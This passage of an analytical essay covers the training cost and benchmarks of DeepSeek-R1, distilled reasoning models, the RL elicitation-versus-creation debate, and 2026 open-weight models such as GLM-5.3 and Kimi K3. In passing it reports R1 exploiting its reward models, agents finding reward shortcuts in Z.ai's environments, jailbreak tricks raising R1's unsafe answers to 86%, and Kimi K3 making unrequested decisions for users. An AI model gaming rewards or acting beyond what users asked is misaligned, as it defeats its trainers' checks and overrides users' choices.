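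The team trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Guo and colleagues report that its average score on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

The attempts also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, and the model began to recheck its own steps without being shown how. DeepSeek calls this self-evolution, but some of it had more ordinary causes. The sharpest jump in both length and accuracy came at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt to about 65,000 tokens. According to *OR Else*, later researchers also identified a bias in GRPO that can favour longer answers even when the extra length doesn't help.

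### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model followed instructions badly. For R1, the team went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in a more natural style. After a round of reinforcement learning, this model generated about 600,000 worked solutions that passed a check. The team fine-tuned the base model on these and on 200,000 other examples, such as writing and translation. The last round of reinforcement learning used both checkable problems and reward models for helpfulness and safety. The team used these reward models only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led the model to exploit them.

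All this work added only about two points on AIME (77.9 to 79.8), but it raised the result on AlpacaEval, where a language model scores answers to general requests, from 24.7 to 87.6. The result on a test of following precise instructions rose from 46.6 to 83.3. Without the people who checked and rewrote the data, DeepSeek would have had a model that was strong at contest problems but that few people wanted to talk to. Their role is easy to overlook because the project is known for doing without human examples.

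### What the $294,000 covers

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of the base model, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives the cost of developing R1 from it. Both assume a rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on long passages | 119,000 | $238,000 |
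| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The reasoning stage therefore cost about 5% of the total. This $294,000 is similar to the $193,000 estimated earlier for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, although leading companies have since begun to spend far more on post-training. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* makes the figure look stranger than it is by comparing this one stage with the full cost of training OpenAI's foundation models, which Sam Altman had said was "much more" than $100 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* does say that the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for the base model.

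DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are believable. By the rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ per reported GPU-hour. That is slightly more than the Allen Institute achieved per GPU-hour with Olmo 3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to estimate 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. It prices them at only $2.9 million because it assumes a cheaper hourly rate. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours and performed no better. The two models were trained on similar amounts of text, so most of that elevenfold saving comes from V3 having one eleventh as many active parameters.

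DeepSeek's V3 report says that its cost figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". The R1 table leaves out the experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, the reinforcement learning on 7- and 16-billion-parameter models that produced no useful gain, and two other methods that the team tried and dropped. Neither figure includes salaries, and the R1 paper lists 18 core contributors and well over a hundred others. Costing the chips at a rental price of $2 an hour also assumes that somebody else has built the cluster. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and buying that many similar chips would cost around $51 million at the price given earlier of about $200,000 for eight H100s.

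The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The range is wide mostly because the estimates differ in what they include. A rough calculation supports the lower end for computing alone. Final runs made up 18% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3, and 10 to 23% of research computing at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, and its final runs cost $5.9 million, its computing would have cost between $26 million and $59 million in total. Ettinger and colleagues use DeepSeek's $5.576 million as their example of a single dollar figure. For Olmo 3 they reported elapsed time instead, which they considered more representative.

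Anyone who downloads the base model can avoid most of these costs, but training R1-Zero still took 512 H800 GPUs for more than eight days and a team able to keep a very large reinforcement learning run stable. DeepSeek released the weights and samples of the data but not the full training set, so an outsider could follow the method without being able to repeat the run.

### R1 beside o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1, which was about a month older than R1. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

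| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider (editing code in several languages) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
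| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming but trailed it in factual recall. The largest gap in the table is on SimpleQA, and post-training did little to close it, since the base model scored 20.1 and the ordinary V3 assistant 24.9. Test problems can leak into pretraining data, so the AIME of February 2025 is a fairer comparison than the 2024 one. On the 2025 exam, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. The two also seemed close in everyday use. A week after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Gemini model on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between anonymous answers, in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

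R1's safeguards were much weaker than o1's. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25% of a set of risky questions, compared with 9% for o1. When the testers added known tricks for getting round refusals to the questions, R1's share rose to 86% and o1's to 12%. Filters around R1 brought its share down to 4%, but a downloaded copy runs without them, so DeepSeek advises developers to add their own.

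R1 was also free to download but hard to run. DeepSeek's instructions for using it assume 16 H800s.

### The distilled models

To reach people with less hardware, DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples it had made for R1. It used no reinforcement learning on these models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, against 26.7 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of that model. The 7-billion version scored 55.5 and the 1.5-billion version 28.9, while GPT-4o scored 9.3.

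The 1.5-billion-parameter version, small enough for a phone, thus beat GPT-4o at contest mathematics and had a higher Codeforces rating (954 to 759). It scored lower than GPT-4o on the other two tests, GPQA (33.8 to 49.9) and LiveCodeBench (16.9 to 32.9). The 32-billion version beat GPT-4o on both.

For a team with a small model, distilling R1 was cheaper and gave better results than repeating R1's training. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times. At the efficiency and price of Olmo 3, that would cost roughly $3,300 to $5,000 for the 32-billion-parameter model and about $1,000 or less for the 7-billion one, ignoring the extra computation that long passages need. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, but the result scored 47.0 on AIME, more than 25 points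 below the distilled version.

### Reasoning for $14

Within weeks, academics had found out how few examples such copying needs. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which costs about $14 at $2 an hour. The s1 paper compares the result with other models of the time:

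| Model | Worked examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 (32B) | 1,000 from Gemini | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Bespoke (32B) | 17,000 from R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1-distilled Qwen (32B) | 800,000 from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| o1-preview | unknown | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

The $14 covered only the last step. The team had first collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini solve them all. It then tested two Qwen models on the questions, used Claude to grade the answers, and discarded every question that either model got right. From the remaining 24,496 it drew 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long solutions. Choosing the 1,000 at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered the AIME score by around 30 points on average, while training on all 59,000 examples improved little on the selected 1,000.

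Claude graded only 54% of the 1,000 solutions as correct. The team kept the wrong ones because it wanted to teach the process of reasoning. The model improved this much even though nearly half of its examples were wrong, which suggests that it already had the mathematical ability and was learning to work at length.

Part of s1's AIME score comes from making the model think for longer when it is used. Whenever the model is about to stop thinking, the program deletes the end-of-thinking marker and adds "Wait", which often makes the model check its answer. This raised the score from 50.0 to 56.7, or from 15 problems to 17, and stopped helping after about six repetitions. The abstract says s1 beats o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics, which is the relative difference between scores of 56.7 and 44.6, a lead of 12 points. On GPQA, s1 was 14 points behind o1-preview.

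Google later stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, so nobody can now collect its solutions as the team originally did. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records that a follow-up, s1.1, replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's. Because R1's weights are public, no provider can cut off access to its reasoning.

Two other projects of early 2025 became nearly as well known. *LIMO*, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 worked solutions and reported 57.1% on AIME 2024. TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley, repeated R1-Zero's method on a small scale for under $30. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and the model learned to try combinations and check them. Success at one game doesn't show that $30 of training improves a model's reasoning in general.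 In November 2025 the Chinese company Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, built on a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Weibo put its training cost at $7,800 and its AIME 2024 score at 80.3%, just above R1's, but it scored more than 20 points below R1 on GPQA.

In the table above, going from 1,000 examples to 800,000 added 16 points on AIME but less than three on GPQA. This is consistent with *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), which found that longer reasoning was not yet an effective way to improve results on tasks that depend on factual knowledge. It tested 14 reasoning models, including R1's distilled versions, whose reasoning it extended by adding "Wait" up to 12 times. Longer reasoning can help a model use a fact it has, but a small model can store fewer facts.

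### Does the training add ability or draw it out?

R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold during reinforcement learning, even though the model was shown no worked solutions at that stage. It may have learned to reason, or it may have learned to do reliably what V3-Base could already do occasionally. DeepSeek's own account is closer to the second explanation. The pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

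To check whether the method depended on leaked text from o1, the team used it to train Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba had released that model a month before o1, so its training data could not have included a reasoning model's output. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, so the method doesn't depend on such text. But Qwen2-Math-7B was a base model specialised in mathematics, whereas DeepSeek's early attempts with its own 7- and 16-billion-parameter models had failed.

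Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for drawing out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 92%. Pass@k with a large k therefore shows whether a model can solve a problem at all, while pass@1 shows how reliably it does so.

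On several mathematics tests, the models trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than the base models when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small. The base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. In a hypothetical example, the base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. The trained model is much better to use, because average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but it can solve fewer problems, so average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

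GRPO's rule helps explain why, because a problem gives no training signal when every attempt at it fails, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. These are the problems on which the model would need to learn something new. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 98 out of 100 of R1's groups of 16 would contain no correct attempt.

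*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), an early reply, objects that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. The objection has some force for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. When the researchers also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models outperformed the base models at every k.

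Another response was to train for longer. In the ProRL project, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that extended reinforcement learning kept widening the range of problems a model could solve on some hard programming tasks and on tasks unlike its training data, but that the gains levelled off on others. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), which reviews this work, suggests that apparently conflicting results often come from how well the base model already suited the task. This seems the most useful explanation so far. Qwen models had seen so much mathematics that there was little new left to find, while an unfamiliar kind of puzzle leaves more room for improvement. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reaches a more sceptical conclusion, finding that the usual recipe mainly preserves the range of problems the base model could solve. It adds that nobody should expect the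 recipe to turn GPT-2 into an advanced reasoner.

Research from 2026 increasingly suggests that the same training run can make some problems solvable and others unsolvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all of 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others, so the total hid the gains. Training only on problems that the base model had failed in all of eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on hard tests. The first result needs some caution, because a problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256. Some of the "unsolvable" problems were therefore probably just very unlikely to be solved.

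That difficulty affects the whole debate over whether training expands a model's ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) says that it does so only if the trained model solves a problem that the base model could not solve with unlimited attempts. But a language model gives every token some probability, so it would eventually write any answer unless the sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens. In practice, "could not solve" has to mean "did not solve within a set number of attempts", and the conclusion can change with that number.

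Studies of the models' internals have had mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were close to zero early in training and grew steadily, which it takes as evidence that training created them. Most of the features it examined already existed and became stronger. The newest study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026), concludes that training changes which outputs the model produces but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors much as they were. Arithmetic errors are a small part of reasoning, so both findings can be true.

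*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the debate should be about whether training only reweights what a model already does, rather than whether it uses reinforcement learning. Reweighting alone can only draw out existing ability. Reinforcement learning can help create new ability when the system around the model also adds search, interaction with an environment or new information.

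For most users the distinction matters less than it may seem. Someone with a single question needs the first answer to be right, because they can't pick the one good answer out of 256 without already knowing it. A programmer with a set of tests can use them to find it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are most valuable on problems the base model solves only occasionally, which are also the problems that models tend to stop solving after training.

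Whichever side of the dispute is right, a small team's results depend on its base model. Reinforcement learning can make the model more reliable on problems it already sometimes solves, but going further requires outside help, such as a graded series of easier problems or solutions from a stronger model. DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen suggests that solutions from a stronger model are the better value, as long as someone else has trained and released that model.

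## GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: how close open models came in 2026

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that scored within three points of the best closed model on a widely used index. Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that it kept the base model of GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that every gain came from post-training. This nearly matches the case described by the access argument, in which adaptation alone takes an existing base model close to the frontier. Moonshot had come similarly close a month earlier with Kimi K3, but it used a base model nearly three times the size of its previous one.

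Z.ai's base model was expensive to train. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the first model in the series, describes a model with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have cost about $14 million at Olmo 3's efficiency and prices. GLM-5.2 has the same dimensions, so its base model probably cost about as much.

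### Practice tasks and their graders

DeepSeek trained R1 on problems whose answers a program could check, while Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in environments, which are simulated workspaces where the model attempts a task with files, tools and a computer. Z.ai wrote in its launch post, quoted by Constellation Research, that it wanted tasks that look "less like coding exercises and more like real units of expert work". In one task, the model is given a machine learning engineer's working environment and has to find out why a training program is slow, speed it up, and prove that the faster version still gives correct results.

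People could not build enough of these by hand, so Z.ai had AI agents build them. Baseten, which sells access to the model, describes the procedure in *GLM 5.3*. Research agents turn patterns from real work into runnable tasks, and a judge agent checks that each task can be solved. Another program writes a grader for the task without seeing the reference solution. Z.ai then checks that the grader rewards the known correct solution and gives nothing to a run in which the agent did nothing or stopped halfway. Training on a grader that rewarded inaction would teach the model to do nothing. Z.ai also searched records of earlier attempts for shortcuts that earned a reward without solving the task.

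Long tasks are a problem for GRPO, the method behind R1, because it can't score any attempt until the whole group has finished, and some attempts at a software task take far longer than others. Z.ai's replacement, single-rollout asynchronous optimisation, learns from each attempt as it arrives. A single attempt has no group average to be compared with, so Z.ai went back to training a value model, as PPO does. The model also changes while a long attempt is running, and learning from stale attempts can make training collapse, so the method limits how much any one token can influence training. When an attempt becomes too long for the model to read at once, the program summarises the history and the model continues from the summary.

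Z.ai and Moonshot both finish training by combining several specialist models into one. Each company trains the specialists separately, then uses them as teachers for a student model. The student writes its own answers, and a teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, training makes that token less likely. Because the method needs the teacher's probabilities, a company can only use its own models or other open-weight models as teachers.

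### Before and after

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks at a command line) | 81.0 | 88.2 | Z.ai |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (a newer, harder set) | 4.6 | 28.3 | Z.ai |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | Z.ai |
| SWE-Marathon (long software projects) | 19.4 | 42.5 | Z.ai |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | Z.ai |
| Toolathlon Verified (using many tools) | 59.9 | 73.0 | the test's official service |
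| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 78.1 | Proximal |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, a rating) | 1,508 | 1,769 | Artificial Analysis |

Outsiders ran the last three tests, which also show large gains. GDPval-AA is an Elo rating, like those in chess. By the usual Elo formula, a lead of 261 points means GLM-5.3's work would beat GLM-5.2's in about 82% of comparisons. GLM-5.3 also scored slightly above Claude Fable 5 (1,743) and GPT-5.6 Sol (1,730), although a lead of 26 points means winning only 54% of the time. Some of Z.ai's own results call for more caution. On SWE-Marathon, for example, Z.ai removed anti-cheating checks that it thought rejected honest solutions, and used a language model to look for cheating instead.

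Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, also combines nine evaluations into Intelligence Index. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports the results at the time of launch. GLM-5.3 scored 60, up seven points from GLM-5.2 and level with Kimi K3, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 scored 61. (In September, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index, so later scores are on a different scale.)

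General knowledge improved least. GLM-5.3 scored 34% on a test of factual accuracy, well below other leading models. This fits the pattern in Olmo 3 and R1, where post-training improved reasoning far more than recall.

These results are the best support so far for the access argument's third premise, that adaptation supplies most of the difference. But both models had been through heavy post-training, so the comparison shows what more of it can add, not how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from the base model. Z.ai also hasn't published how much computation it added between the two, so nobody outside the company can work out how much doubling post-training improves a model.

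### Kimi K3 and the case for a larger base

Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, of which 104.2 billion are active, compared with 1.04 trillion and 32.6 billion for Kimi K2. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, describes Moonshot's reasoning. Open-weight developers had quickly taken up reinforcement learning but kept applying it to base models of around a trillion parameters. Moonshot expected these developers' models to end up much alike while closed models pulled further ahead, so it enlarged the base model as well.

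Moonshot published these scores with the launch post, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence*, in July:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
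| GDPval-AA v2 | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,748 |

Moonshot ran most of the K3 tests itself and took the GDPval-AA ratings from Artificial Analysis. It acknowledged that K3 trailed the two closed models overall and that users would notice a gap beyond what the scores showed. It also warned that K3 sometimes made unrequested decisions on the user's behalf.

Tables like these can't be combined. Fable 5 scored 84.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Moonshot's table and 88.0 in Z.ai's, because a score depends partly on the software that connects the model to its tools. On AutomationBench, K3 scored 30.8 in Moonshot's table and 46.7 in Z.ai's, but Z.ai used a later version of the test. Both differences are larger than the three-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.

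GLM-5.3 caught up with K3 on the Intelligence Index within a month, with little more than a quarter of the parameters, which seems to count against Moonshot's bet on size. Moonshot then upgraded its own base in the same way, launching Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and releasing the weights on 4 November. The model is the same size as K3, and according to the company statement in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the upgrade used significantly more computing in post-training. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's own Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 65.7 for K3.1 Pro, 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. A large base and long post-training therefore seem to be complementary.

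### How many months behind

The most recent measurement, by the researcher Sebastian Raschka in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses a separate index from Artificial Analysis that keeps one scale over time. He defined each open-weight model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights becoming public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model when it came out in December.

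By this measure, the best open model of late 2026 was hardly closer than Llama had been two years before. The lag has risen and fallen with each release instead of steadily shrinking. The figure also shows an open model's lag at its smallest, because the lag grows each day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

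Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 open models have lagged the leading models by an average of four months and 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The same 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so a given gap in points doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a margin of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the 150.0 that GPT-5 scored eight months earlier and nearly reaches the 159.4 that GPT-5.5 Pro scored three days later. Models share some of the error, so comparisons between them are more precise than the range suggests, but the lag for any one model could easily be three or six months instead of four.

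Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure by fitting trends to METR's time horizons, with open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla calculates that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead would mean that they handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. It puts the doubling time for open models at 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, which shows how little can be concluded from a fit to a few recent models. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

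The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag. It judged that GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. The lag looked much shorter on a single coding test, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that GLM-5.2 came within a point of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, when the testing company vals.ai ran every model through the same software.

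The choice of test therefore changes the estimated gap by months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that it is a mistake to judge all models by one fixed set. In Z.ai's own table, for example, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were too close to the ceiling to show how far the GLM models trailed. GLM-5.2 was eight points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, but 30 points behind the best closed model on the newer Terminal-Bench 3.0 (4.6 against 34.6). GLM-5.3 was less than a point behind Sol on the old test and six points behind the leader on the new one.

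### What the public comparison can hide

All these measurements compare publicly available models. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert thinks release timing is probably the largest single reason Chinese companies keep up. He estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic spend months on testing and preparation. He thinks both very likely have much better models in house. If a closed company holds a finished model for two months and an open one for a few days, a public lag of four months is a real lag of about six. Customers can ignore this difference because they can't use unreleased models, but it means the public lag understates what the leaders' extra spending has bought them.

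Tuning to benchmarks could also make an open model look better than it is. Companies commonly buy training data aimed at the public tests on which they are behind. Lambert doesn't think Z.ai's scores are fake, but he suspects that it cares slightly more about those tests than its American rivals do, because the results affect its share price. He also argues that GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the American models. Z.ai could concentrate on coding and similar work, and its flagship reads only text. OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve large businesses with many different uses. A company that gives up some abilities can do better on the rest, and an average over coding-heavy tests would not show what it gave up.

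Safety measures cause a smaller distortion. When Fable 5 declines a request under its usage policy, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and testers score the two models' combined output. Some of Fable 5's published results therefore include answers from a weaker model.

Lambert again gives distillation only a minor role, since a company can't simply distil environments. He reports that American data companies are selling to Chinese laboratories, and that the sales may include the same environments the leading American companies train on. His evidence is partly rumour, and he says the size of the market is very uncertain.

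### Is post-training still cheap?

R1's reasoning stage took about 5% of the total computation, and the separate post-training of Olmo 3's reasoning version took 8.6% as much as training its base. The clearest 2026 disclosure of this split comes from SKT, a Korean telecommunications company. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens. Pretraining used about 8.2 trillion of those, which leaves between 3 and 4% for post-training. Post-training's share of computation is higher than its share of tokens, because the token count leaves out the computation used to generate attempts.

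The leading open-weight companies publish less. Moonshot has not given a cost for K3. For the earlier K2, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* cites a figure of $4.6 million, which CNBC attributed to an unnamed source. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If K2.5 has as many active parameters as K2, and K3 was trained on as much text as K2.5, then training K3 took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $37 million at Olmo 3's rates. That would be half the computation used for the largest Llama 3 and less than a third of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative.

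The cost of K3's post-training can only be guessed. According to genaiassembling's account of the technical report, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which the model works on a task, during reinforcement learning and evaluation. R1-Zero, which had 37 billion active parameters, learned from about 5.3 million attempts. If each sandbox held one attempt of the same length as R1-Zero's, K3's reinforcement learning took 27 times the computation, which scales R1-Zero's $202,000 up to about $5.5 million. That would be about 15% of the guess for pretraining. The estimate wrongly counts some sandboxes that were only for testing, but it also omits the training of the nine teacher models, and attempts at long software tasks probably run much longer than R1-Zero's.

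This evidence is imprecise, but it is consistent with what the companies say. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3 to more environments, more varied tasks and more computation, and Moonshot says much the same of K3.1 Pro. Post-training still seems to cost less than pretraining, but it now costs more than it did for R1, and GPU-hour counts leave out the work of designing environments and graders.

An outsider who wanted to train these models further would face the memory problem again. At 12 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of K3 would take 33 terabytes, the memory capacity of 417 H100s. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, describe adding K3 to the training service sold by their company, Applied Compute. They had to redesign parts of their system because K3 put so much strain on training, communication and storage. Adapters reduce the memory needed, but an outsider would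 still need the environments, and Z.ai has not disclosed the data it used for GLM-5.3. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full data recipe.

Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 lists 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 versions with weights rounded to take less memory, and three fine-tuned versions. This suggests that people who publish modified versions of the model mostly shrink it rather than fine-tune it. Companies may have fine-tuned many more versions in private, and automated systems can inflate the download count.

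### What it takes to run them

At 8 bits a parameter takes one byte and at 4 bits half a byte, so the weights alone need this much memory, with the number of 80 GB H100s that would hold it in brackets:

| Model | Parameters | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB (10) | 377 GB (5) |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.78 trillion | 2,780 GB (35) | 1,390 GB (18) |

A working system needs more memory than this, because the model also stores intermediate results for all the text it is reading. At 4 bits, GLM-5.3 fits on one server with eight H100s, which costs about $200,000 to buy at the price given earlier, or $16 an hour to rent at $2 per GPU. Rounding the weights to 4 bits may make the model less accurate. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights from fine-tuning onwards, but keeps some parts at higher precision, so the files total 1.56 terabytes. The developers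 of vLLM, a program for running models, say K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's much larger GB300 chips. The Dell catalogue on Hugging Face lists only one type of server for K3, which uses B300s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, and even 64 H100s would cost $1.6 million.

Most users will pay a host rather than run these models themselves. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written for GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 cost $3 and $15 at launch, and K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10. At Z.ai's price, a server rented for $16 an hour breaks even only if it writes about 3.6 million tokens an hour around the clock, ignoring the charge for tokens read. That is about 1,000 tokens a second, or eleven conversations running constantly at the speed of Z.ai's own service. A small team would rarely have that much work, so it is more likely to run the model itself for privacy and control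 than to save money.

Open-weight models are not always cheaper to use than closed ones. In Artificial Analysis's tests at the time of GLM-5.3's launch, a task cost an average of $0.68 with GLM-5.3 and $2.34 with Claude Opus 5. But with Kimi K3 it cost $0.84, the same as with Grok 4.6, a closed model that scored a point higher. A model with a lower price per token can still cost as much per task if it uses more tokens.

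The gap to the frontier is also wider for anyone who will only use their own hardware. Mozilla found that the best open model that fitted on one server scored 52.6 on the version of the Intelligence Index used until September, and the best that fitted on one GPU scored 40, while the leading closed model scored 63. Mozilla describes K3 as open but not runnable by most of the people who have it. They can get within three or four months of the frontier only by using a model on someone else's machines, so they depend on a host much as they would with a closed model. However, several hosts can compete to offer the same open weights. K3.1 Pro's licence limits this competition a little, because a company that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting the model has to sign an agreement with Moonshot.

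### Customers, and the size of the teams

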